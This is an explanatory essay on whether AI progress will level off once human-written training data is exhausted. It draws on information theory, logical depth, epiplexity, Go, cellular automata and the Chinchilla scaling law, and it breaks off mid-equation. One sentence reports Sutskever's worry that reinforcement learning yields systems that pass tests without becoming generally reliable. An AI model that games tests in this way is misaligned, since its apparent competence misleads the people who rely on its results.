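# Human-made structure in AI training data, and what follows if it runs out

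## The argument and who makes it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train them on enormous collections of writing, almost all of it produced by people. Some researchers and investors argue that the models work as well as they do because people had already spent centuries turning a disorderly world into orderly, predictable text, and that progress must level off once the models have learned what that text holds.

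*Structure* here means regularity in data that a learner can pick up and reuse. The *stock* is all recorded human-made data that developers could use for training. *Exhaustion* is the point at which they have trained models on nearly all of the stock. A *plateau* is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement on a stated measure, either to near zero or to the pace at which people make discoveries. The argument combines two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether models draw on structure that people made, and the second is whether a plateau follows when that structure runs out.

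### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who builds mathematical models of these systems, gave an example of how a model continues a text in AI + a16z's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In his example, the text so far is the word "protein", and the model assigns each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all get a probability of about zero, but "synthesis" and "shake" get much more. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If it picks "synthesis", the likely continuations all concern biology, and if it picks "shake", they concern the gym.

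Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to assign these probabilities well. The program works through text from the internet, books and other sources. At each position it compares its prediction with the token that the human writer actually used, then adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this token would have been slightly more probable. Developers track the average error, which they call the loss:

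loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits. A blind guess among 50,000 tokens gives about 15.6 bits. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero, because a writer who has written "protein" could continue in more than one way.

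Misra's picture also helps to show why structure matters so much. It is a table with one row for every possible prompt, and each row lists the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the number of rows would be about 37,600 digits long, far larger than the number of electrons in all the galaxies. No computer could store such a table, so language models use a compressed approximation. This is possible because most of the rows are for gibberish prompts that nobody would write, and the rest resemble one another in ways that a model can learn. If the text were random, a model would have no such patterns to use for compression.

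More data has helped because many useful patterns are rare. A model can more easily tell a rule from a coincidence after two thousand examples of a legal phrase or a programming trick than after two. Larger models also need more text. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that these systems require as much training data as they have parameters. The scaling hypothesis is the belief that more data, longer training and more parameters will keep improving performance. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Sutskever perhaps its most influential proponent. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to model size, data and computation. These formulas show real gains, but each further improvement of a given size requires a multiple of the resources used before.

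### Exponential growth and S-shaped curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every period, like money at compound interest. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, begins in the same way and then bends towards a ceiling. In its simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

r × x × (1 − x/K)

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial rate of growth. While x stands at 1 per cent of K the term in brackets is 0.99, and the curve is exponential for all practical purposes. Growth is fastest in absolute terms at half of K and fades after that.

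A forecaster with only the early part of the curve therefore cannot tell from its shape whether there is a ceiling, let alone where it is. Growth that looks exponential is weak evidence that it will continue without limit, and the observation that most things turn out to be sigmoids is weak evidence that it will stop soon. Anyone who predicts a plateau needs an independent reason to believe in a particular K. The finite stock of human-made data is the most concrete reason available, which is probably why the argument has spread.

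### Casado and Misra on human-made structure

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z who once wrote physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the fullest statement of the idea in *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He starts by describing the universe as self-similar (as complicated at one scale as at another), non-linear (so that small differences grow and long predictions fail) and heavy-tailed (so that exceptions outnumber common cases once one removes the duplicates). Most Google searches repeat earlier ones, for instance, but if each distinct search counts only once, most are unusual.

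People simplified the universe because they had to live in it. They decided that one thing was a tree and another a rock, although a biologist could as well speak of cells, and a grove of aspens may be a single organism. Casado says this work took some 3,000 years. The resulting description leaves out too much for anyone to reconstruct the universe from it. It is also far more regular than the universe, and a model trained on it recovers that regularity much as a file-compression program would. "We did all the hard work," he told Labenz. He also cited a paper in which, as he recalled, models did well on exactly the collections of text that the ordinary compression program gzip could shrink. Developers also spend money on people who write and label examples for the later stages of training, which he roughly estimated at half the budget for Meta's Llama 3. If machines could make sense of the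 world unaided, he suggested, companies would not pay for so much human labour.

The compression result fits Casado's view that models learn regularities in text. It does not establish his stronger claim that these regularities contain no information about the world, since a good description of the world would also make text easier to compress.

He said that people always seem to be at the start of an exponential, and it always proves to be a sigmoid. He drew a comparison with self-driving cars, which many thought were a solved problem after an early triumph. Two decades and, by his figure, nearly 100 billion dollars later, a ride still cost about three times as much as an Uber. He expected AI assistants to go the same way. They would handle the common 80 per cent of tasks, and engineers would then redesign websites to suit them, as farmers plant strawberries in rows to suit picking machines.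 This argument rests on precedent and the heavy tail of less common tasks, not on a shortage of text. The closest he came to describing a shortage was a remark that collecting data, like adding computing power, brings diminishing returns. The ceiling he described would remain even if the supply of human writing were endless, because more writing would contain more human abstractions and still not be the universe itself.

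Labenz's best counterexample was Evo, a model from the Arc Institute with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens of DNA from bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Researchers altered a gene in the input and measured how far the model's confidence in the rest of the sequence fell. A large fall indicated that the organism could not do without the gene. No person had put that structure into the data. Casado said he fully expected models to learn unknown regularities in specialised fields, and he compared the achievement to computer simulation, which physicists have used for decades. He also accepted that synthetic data, which a model produces in place of a person, works in what he called axiomatic areas such as chess and arithmetic, where fixed rules narrow the search. But he denied that competence of this kind would carry over from one field to another. He therefore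 keeps a claim about generality but gives up the broader claim that all useful structure has to come from people.

Labenz also questioned how high the ceiling is. He was willing to believe that progress would flatten eventually, but he saw no reason for it to flatten below the best human performance, particularly if developers added DNA, protein and computer-log data to the text. Casado answered that no dataset short of the universe itself will predict the universe. That may be true, but people cannot predict the universe either, and a model could outperform them without coming close to predicting it.

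Casado and Misra have since returned to the subject. *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), an automated summary of an a16z podcast from October 2025, reports Misra as saying that the rapid advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had begun to plateau, and that later gains were more like a better camera on each new iPhone. It also quotes him as saying that self-improvement would work up to a point, beyond which models can only generate what they have been trained on. In the March 2026 podcast, Casado restated his account in Misra's vocabulary, and Misra agreed with it. Casado said that people map a very complex universe onto a simpler surface, or manifold, and write it down, and that models learn the manifold and can move around on it but cannot make a new one.

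Misra's evidence in that conversation was an experiment he calls a Bayesian wind tunnel. He and his colleagues gave small, untrained models problems that had too many possible cases to memorise, but for which the researchers could calculate exactly how a perfect reasoner would revise its probabilities with each new piece of evidence. Transformers, the standard design for language models, matched the right answer to within a thousandth of a bit. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the further claim that such a mechanism can never leave the manifold rests on Misra's reasoning about correlation and causation, and above all on a thought experiment about whether a model could have discovered relativity. On AI + a16z, he also proposed a remedy, "not larger models with more tokens" but a different architecture that keeps learning after training and builds models of cause and effect. Neither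 he nor Casado traced the limit to a lack of data.

Casado was not announcing a plateau at the time, either. In Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, which a16z's *AI’s Capital Flywheel* (2026) dates to February 2026, he said that a model company with a team of ten or twenty people could raise money and release a better model within a year. Sarah Wang, his colleague at a16z, added that money buys capability as long as the scaling laws hold.

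### Sutskever on peak data

The claim about exhaustion comes from Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said that December at NeurIPS, a leading research conference on machine learning. His reason, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, was that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data". A month earlier he had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were having similar problems.

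The comparison with fuel is somewhat misleading because a power station destroys the coal it burns, while a model can train on a book more than once and leave it intact for other models. The Decoder suggested that Sutskever had in mind the knowledge in the text, which copying does not increase. People publish every day, so his statement that data is not growing is also too strong if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that the stock of data grows more slowly than developers' use of it, and researchers have tried to estimate when use will catch up with the stock.

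Sutskever thought that existing data could still take AI further, but that the shortage would eventually force developers to train models in another way, according to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*. He named three candidates: agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal), synthetic data (which he called a big challenge), and more computation when a model answers a question. He also drew on biology, as McKay reported in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. Brain size rises regularly with body size across mammals, but the ancestors of humans followed a different pattern, and Sutskever took this as a hint that AI might also find a new way to scale. By 2025 he had grown sceptical of reinforcement learning, a popular method in which a model tries actions and developers adjust it according to a reward. Bytepawn's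 *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* summarises his worry that it was producing systems that pass tests without becoming reliable in general.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said early in 2025 that AI training had used up practically all human knowledge in 2024. He expected models to continue on synthetic data, writing essays and grading their own work, though he conceded that a model may have trouble telling a true answer from an invented one. TRT World reported his remarks alongside a warning from Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute in London, who said that relying heavily on synthetic material brings diminishing returns and can lead to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and accuracy.

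### The argument in four premises

Put together, these statements yield an argument that none of the speakers makes in full:

1. People put the structure into the data.
2. Models owe their abilities to that structure.
3. The stock of such data is finite and grows more slowly than developers' use of it.
4. No other source supplies structure fast enough to take its place.

Therefore progress levels off once models have learned what the stock holds.

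Casado asserts the first two premises for language, and Sutskever supplies the third. Misra comes closest to the fourth when he says that self-improvement runs out, but he attributes this to the architecture. A better architecture might get more from the same text.

Each step of the argument needs different evidence. Whether people are the only source of structure (premise 1) depends partly on what structure is, and the DNA model already counts against any version of the premise that covers all data. The claim that models owe their abilities to human-made structure (premise 2) would look incomplete if models reliably produced results that nobody had recorded, so tests of discovery are relevant to it. Researchers can check the size and growth of the stock (premise 3) by counting. The claim that nothing can replace it (premise 4) can be tested by experiments that train models repeatedly on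 the same text, on rewritten text or on text from other models. Other relevant experiments have models learn by trial and reward, an approach that the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect to overtake learning from human data. The conclusion can be tested more simply, by looking at how fast AI has improved since people began to forecast exhaustion.

The four premises, even if true, do not establish the conclusion. Exhaustion concerns what models have trained on, while the plateau is supposed to arrive when they have learned what the text contains. A model can train on a passage without learning most of what is in it, so better algorithms might extract more from a fixed stock for years after developers have collected the last of it. Whether progress appears to stop also depends on how it is measured. Labenz pointed out that a smooth, modest improvement can suddenly make a model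 more useful if it becomes reliable enough for a job, so the loss could flatten while practical value continued to climb.

A person can also accept the first three premises and reject the conclusion by denying the fourth. Sutskever and Musk accept that there is a shortage and look elsewhere for progress. Casado makes an exception for games and arithmetic, where a machine can generate new problems without limit and check its own answers. The dispute over premise 4 is largely about how much of science, engineering and ordinary work resembles these fields, and Sutskever and Musk would have to show that enough of it does.

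## What structure in data is, and in what sense it can run out

The claims that people put the structure into the data and that models owe their abilities to it both depend on the assumption that structure can be measured. Information theory offers several measures, which differ on what a learner can get from a text, and therefore on when there is nothing left to learn from it.

### Entropy and redundancy

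In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated how predictable written English is. The entropy of a text is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. Its redundancy is how much the regularities of the language constrain it, such as E being common and U tending to follow Q. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56.

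Published tables of letter combinations stopped at three letters, so Shannon turned to people, who know the statistics of their language without having studied them. He asked a reader to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and corrected each mistake. The reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly and, once given "rea", completed "reading lamp" without an error. Mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a later test, a reader who knew the preceding 100 letters guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100. From such scores Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about one bit per letter and its redundancy at roughly 75 per cent. The loss that developers track in pretraining is the same kind of measurement, made with a model instead of a human reader.

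He also noticed that he could replace every correctly guessed letter with a dash and lose no information, as long as the text went to an identical twin of the reader who would make the same guesses. The twin can predict the regular part of the text, so only the letters the reader guessed wrong have to be sent. A trained language model is in much the same position as the twin.

A model can learn little from either randomness or repetition. Suppose one file holds a million fair coin tosses and another holds the letters HT repeated half a million times. The coin tosses have the highest entropy a two-letter file can have, and a model that trains on them for a year will predict new tosses no better than it did at the start. The repeated letters have almost no entropy, and a model learns everything about them from the first few lines. English lies somewhere between, but a middling entropy does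 not guarantee that there is much to learn. A bent coin that lands heads 89 per cent of the time has an entropy of half a bit per toss and so a redundancy of 50 per cent, the same as Shannon's estimate for English from patterns of up to eight letters. Yet the probability of heads is all there is to learn about the coin, while a grammar of English fills a book.

### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, recommends logical depth, a work-based measure he introduced in 1988. He described the value of a message as the work its originator did that its receiver does not have to do. An almanac of the planets' positions contains no more information, in Shannon's sense, than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but it is valuable because its owner does not have to repeat the calculation.

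The formal definition imagines a computer that runs programs typed at random. A few of these programs will happen to print the object in question, which we can call x. Let P(x) be the probability that a random program prints x at all, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b set at 20, the ways of producing x in t steps or fewer make up less than about a millionth of the total probability, so anyone who finds x can be confident that it had a long history. A string of coin tosses is shallow because a program can contain the string and print it. A string of zeros is also shallow because a short loop produces it quickly. Bennett's examples of deep things include a fossil, which is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. Age alone does not make something deep, since an old rock is shallow if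 a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

Bennett's concept of depth is the most exact form of the idea that text stores human effort. Depth obeys what he calls a slow growth law, meaning that no quick process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. If depth is what makes human writing valuable, a developer cannot produce a substitute without running a long computation. A second copy of a book also adds almost nothing. Bennett illustrates this with bacteria, where going from none to one is a large gain in complexity, but growing a bottleful from that one adds little more. Finally, the definition doesn't require a human source, so evolution can produce depth as well as an author can.

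Others have taken depth as a measure of value in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) adopts it with the condition that all of an object's short programs must run slowly, and Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, asked whether the theory of computation could supply a criterion of cultural value that did not depend on human tastes. This goes too far, because depth measures computational work regardless of its purpose, so the output of a long and pointless calculation would qualify. A learner may also be unable to use the work that makes an object deep. Bennett suggests that the second million digits of pi may be deep, although nobody has proved it. They would look random to a language model trained on them, and unless it found a way to compute pi, it would learn nothing that helped it predict the next digit.

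### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the learner's limits part of the definition. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a fixed amount of computing time T, and they choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. For a million coin tosses, the best program is a line or two that gives heads a probability of one half, so nearly all of the million bits count as entropy. For the repeated HT, both terms are tiny. Data has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts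 it so much better that the bits saved exceed the program's extra length.

The division between structure and noise depends on the observer. An encrypted letter is noise to anyone without the key and readable text to anyone who has it. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator (a short program whose results no feasible test can distinguish from chance) has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to feasible computation. Their result for data rich in structure is much weaker. They prove that such data exist under a standard assumption from cryptography, but the proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's size, far more slowly than experiments on real text suggest.

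Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much structure went into the weights. The simple method adds up the gap between the loss at each training step and the final loss, which is the area under the loss curve and above its end point. This area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. A network that learns slowly would give a larger area on the same data, so the estimate depends on tuning the training well. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives figures several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The estimates are therefore better for comparing kinds of data than for measuring how many bits of structure a text contains.

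Their cleanest experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, and each of the 256 rules fits in eight bits. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, which produces noise, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, because the rule produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways. The three programs were equally long and ran for the same time, but only rule 54 gave the models a great deal to learn.

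### What computation can add

A well-known theorem appears to rule this out. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people collected about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X without looking at the world again. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Text that a model writes after training on human text is a Y in this sense. If a parish clerk in 1700 left a baptism out of the register and no other trace of it survives, no amount of rewriting the register will recover the child's name.

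The theorem is correct, but it assumes an observer who can compute without limit. For such an observer, the axioms of geometry already contain every theorem of geometry, and proving one adds nothing. People and machines have finite time, so a proof can give them something they didn't already have.

The board game Go is a good example because its rules are short. Two players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a group with no empty point next to it is removed from the board. Players may not recreate an earlier position. A player may pass, and when both pass in a row, the player who holds more of the board wins.

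The rules of Go imply that some groups of stones are safe from capture, although no rule states this. Suppose a white group encloses two separate empty points, and black has filled every other point around it. To capture the group, black must fill both points. A black stone on either point has no empty neighbour and captures nothing, because white still has the other point, so the stone cannot stay there. Black cannot play on both in one turn, so the group is safe for the rest of the game unless white fills one of the points. Players call these points eyes, and much of their skill is seeing many moves ahead whether a group can make two. Each point on the board can be black, white or empty, which gives more than 10¹⁷² arrangements, and strong play depends on thousands of other regularities like this one.

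A computer with unlimited time could work out the best move in every position of a board game from the rules alone. Any real learner has limited time, so it can learn an enormous amount from expert games that it could not work out from the rules. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about chess with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and ended with megabytes of information about a game that a small program can define.

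Not all computation adds much structure to data. A million games of random legal moves would teach hardly anything beyond the rules, because a short program that picks legal moves at random already predicts them as well as possible. Expert games contain more structure because someone worked out which moves win. How much a learner can gain also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a simulated crisis can teach a risk model a good deal, but may teach it very little if the model is given the simulator's code. Similarly, a learner that had a strong Go player's complete program would have little left to learn from that player's games, but if it had only the rules, it would still have nearly everything to learn from them.

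The inequality therefore means that a model can get no evidence about an unrecorded event by processing what people wrote down, but it may learn a great deal that follows from what they wrote and that nobody had time to work out. How far this helps with ordinary prose is less clear, since prose, unlike a game, has no rules that decide who won. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) had 18 models write essays and estimated their entropy at about 0.6 bits per word, against 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for transcribed speech. This is weak evidence of a difference between model and human text, because the samples were, as Scharringhausen concedes, too small for the method, some of the values came out below zero, and Shannon's figure of one bit per letter would imply several bits per word.

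Predicting a text can also require more reasoning than writing it did. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark that a model that can predict the murderer's name in a detective story must have worked out who did it from the evidence. The novelist didn't have to deduce this, because he or she chose the murderer first. To test the idea, the researchers ran rule 30, a cellular automaton, for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the model had learned to try every combination of hidden cells and discard those that did not fit, which the program that generated the data never does. A model can thus acquire a skill that is absent from the process that produced its data, although an experiment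 this small can't establish whether models can surpass the people who wrote their data.

### What training uses up

Training literally uses up data only in the sense that it leaves less for a given model to learn from it. The text itself doesn't change, but once the model predicts it as well as it ever will, another pass over it adds nothing.

How much of a text remains unlearned depends on the model as well as the text. In Shannon's work on English, each letter carried 3.56 bits of uncertainty for a reader who could see only the previous letter, but about one bit for a reader who could see the previous hundred. The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same large collection of chess games in two formats, with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while inferring the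 moves from the position requires some grasp of how games develop. The models found the position-first format harder to predict and extracted more structure from it. After further training, both sets of models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With small computing budgets, the difference in structure disappeared, presumably because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both formats.

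A fixed collection does have a limit, however. Scaling laws commonly describe the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

loss = E + (N/N₀)^−α + (D/D₀)^−β

where E is the part no model of this kind can remove, and N₀, D₀, α and β are constants fitted to the data. From this formula Finzi and colleagues derive how much structure a learner with unlimited computation could extract from a collection of D tokens:

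S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

More computation raises the extracted structure towards S but not beyond it. More data raises S, but less than in proportion. If β were 0.3, for example, doubling the data would raise S by about 62 per cent.

This makes the exhaustion argument precise. If its assumptions hold, a given kind of learner runs out of things to learn from a given collection of data. But the assumptions are considerable. The formula describes standard training, which treats the data as a sample to be predicted in the order given, and the chess experiment shows that changing the format can change how much there is to learn. The derivation also uses the simpler, less rigorous way of estimating epiplexity, and nobody has observed a language model at the limit.

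### Whether the structure is people's or the world's

Casado argues that text is a lossy simplification that people made for their own use. On The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the example of the concept of a tree, which most speakers also apply to toy trees and cartoon trees, though these have nothing in common with a tree as a biologist knows it. When Labenz cited research that had isolated about 30 million internal features in a language model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Casado replied that these were structure and not meaning. The model had recovered the categories that people put into the text, and those categories may not match the world.

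He is plainly right about some of what models learn. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reviews experiments that compare the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, nearly always gave a higher probability to the verb that agreed with "keys", even though "cabinet" was closer to the verb. This agreement is a convention among English speakers and corresponds to nothing in actual keys or cabinets. Most text mixes such conventions with facts, though. Futrell and Mahowald note that grammar, word frequency and plausibility given knowledge of the world all affect how probable a sentence is. Shannon's reader expected "lamp" after "reading" partly from the habits of English and partly from knowing what stands on a desk.

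A result from Finzi and colleagues supports a modest version of Casado's claim. With equal computing budgets, models learned the most structure from web text, less from chess games and the least from a collection of small images, where over 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Language also came out highest in estimates for a trillion tokens, at roughly the computing budget of Meta's Llama 3 70B. People seem to have concentrated the learnable part of their experience when they wrote it down. But the estimated structure in the images rose considerably when they were encoded in a way that put less emphasis on single pixels, so some of the gap comes from how images are encoded for models.

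Labenz's example, the DNA model Evo, learned from sequences that no person wrote, and from only about 2 per cent as much data as Llama 3. In Bennett's account, a genome reflects both the constraints an organism must meet to be viable and what he calls frozen accidents, outcomes of evolution that could as easily have been different. The constraints are the part a model can learn, and natural selection put them there over a very long history. That history makes a genome deep by Bennett's measure, in the same way that a library is deep.

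Casado's answer was "distribution in, distribution out", and he accepts that models can learn such regularities in specialised fields. That narrows the premise that people put the structure into the data to a claim about breadth, that only human text covers so many subjects at once. People did choose the organisms and sequence them, but in doing so they recorded an order they had not created.

The contrast between human abstractions and the real world may be overstated. Labenz suspected that models, like people, could find shortcuts that make a full simulation of the universe unnecessary. In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that had to predict the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate steps. With little computation, the direct model did better and contained more structure. The researchers infer that it had learned to recognise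 the moving patterns and the outcomes of their collisions, because it did not have enough computation to simulate every step. Describing the automaton through these patterns leaves out most of the cells, but it works because the automaton does behave that way. The concept of a tree could be similar. People chose what counts as a tree, but the concept would not have lasted if trees did not have a good deal in common.

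In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a broader version of the claim that models depend on people. They argued that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use what others have learned. This fits Bennett's picture of a message that saves its receiver work, and it strengthens the premise that models owe their abilities to human-made structure. It does little to support the conclusion, because print also contained only what people had written, yet made the next generation of discoveries easier. If the comparison holds, a model's limit would move as the culture it draws on grows.

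### Data and architecture

If structure comes from the data, then the choice of data ought to matter more than the design of the model. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, claimed in a 2023 blog post that different models trained for long enough on the same dataset end up behaving alike. Jack Morris argued in 2025 that the major advances in AI had each come from opening up a new source of data. Finzi and colleagues start from the view that success often depends less on architecture than on what data a model has seen, and mention that the exponents in scaling laws vary only weakly with architectural details.

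Half of this claim has direct experimental support. In the chess experiment, changing only the format of the games, with the same type of model, improved the models' judgement of positions. Finzi and colleagues also reanalysed a study of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 125 billion tokens. One data-selection method kept shifting training towards the parts of the collection where the loss was falling fastest. The resulting model did better across seven tasks than one trained on the ordinary mixture, and Finzi and colleagues estimate that it had absorbed more structure. The study was not designed to test epiplexity, and they warn that more structure does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

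The other half, that architecture hardly matters once the data are fixed, has less support. In the rule 54 experiment both models saw the same automaton, but beyond a certain computing budget the one that could work step by step suddenly gave a much shorter description of the data, probably because it had found the rule itself. The history of language models also counts against the strong form. Futrell and Mahowald recall that a leading model of 2011, built by Sutskever and colleagues, produced phrases such as "consistent street forests". They attribute the progress of neural networks in the 2010s to new techniques and above all to greater computing power, and English did not become more orderly over that period. Misra may therefore be right that a different architecture would get further, and it would not need more text to do so.

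## What would follow if the stock stopped growing

Suppose developers had trained on nearly all the usable stock and could get very little more. Whether progress then levelled off would depend on how much a larger model could still learn from the same data, and on whether AI systems began to add usable structure of their own. Simple equations show how much the possible outcomes differ.

### Larger models on the same data

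Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. It is the scaling law that Finzi and colleagues used, with the constants arranged differently:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that no model of this kind can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

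Researchers often call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test its advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not match the published results. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points on a chart, and traced the mismatch to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

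L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with the loss in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits.

If D stays at 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, a model with 1 trillion parameters would have a loss of 1.881. With 10 trillion parameters the loss would be 1.863, with 100 trillion it would be 1.855, and no model of any size would get below 1.849. Each tenfold increase in parameters takes about ten times as much computation and removes a little over half of the remaining distance to that limit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a harsher law that counts only the larger of the two penalties instead of adding them. Under that law, a larger model brings no improvement once data is the scarcer resource.

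More data would lower the floor only slightly. If D rose from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, near one published estimate of all usable public text, the data term would fall from 0.032 to 0.011. On average, the model would give the correct token about 2 per cent more probability. The data term would fall from 0.072 to 0.031 with the original constants, and from 0.034 to 0.012 with constants that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted to a different collection of web text. By the corrected formula, the increase from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to 15 trillion had already lowered the data term by 0.10.

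These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the data used to fit it. The largest training set in the original experiments held about 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times that. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating so far. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, larger than the entire fall of 0.021.

Later tests justify the warning. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted runs widened. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, the Chinchilla law's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's advice on balancing model size against data, but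 that advice can be correct even if the predicted losses are wrong.

### Why a flat loss need not mean flat ability

Missing out on a fall of 0.021 in loss could matter to developers who ran out of text, because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, took as much computation as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.026 below Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. One pair of models cannot establish how much a given fall in loss raises exam marks, and the same fall might make more or less difference to a stronger model.

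The average also doesn't show which predictions improved. If the whole 0.021 came from one token in a hundred, perhaps the tokens that determine whether a proof succeeds, the model would give the correct token in those places about eight times as much probability as before.

A model's ability can also rise while its loss stays flat, because part of the loss comes from choices that don't affect whether an answer is right. Two programmers can meet the same specification with different variable names and layouts, and no model can know which version a programmer will choose, but a program that passes every test is correct either way. Majumdar therefore argues that performance on fully specified code and formal proofs has no limit short of perfect reliability. The limit is lower for creative writing, because what counts as a good answer depends partly on the reader's taste.

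Small gains in reliability per step can also make a model much better at long tasks. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. These figures illustrate Labenz's point about thresholds. A developer could make such a gain without making the model any better at predicting web pages.

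Developers also continue to train models after pretraining. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, observe that these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Models can also use more computation on each answer. The Chinchilla law covers neither of these, so it is good evidence that one kind of training on one body of text can reduce loss only so far, but much weaker evidence that the abilities of AI systems will plateau.

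### A stock that AI adds to

The calculation so far treats the stock as fixed. In practice people keep adding to it, and AI systems may add to it as well. A simple equation for this is

dS/dt = h + c × S^p

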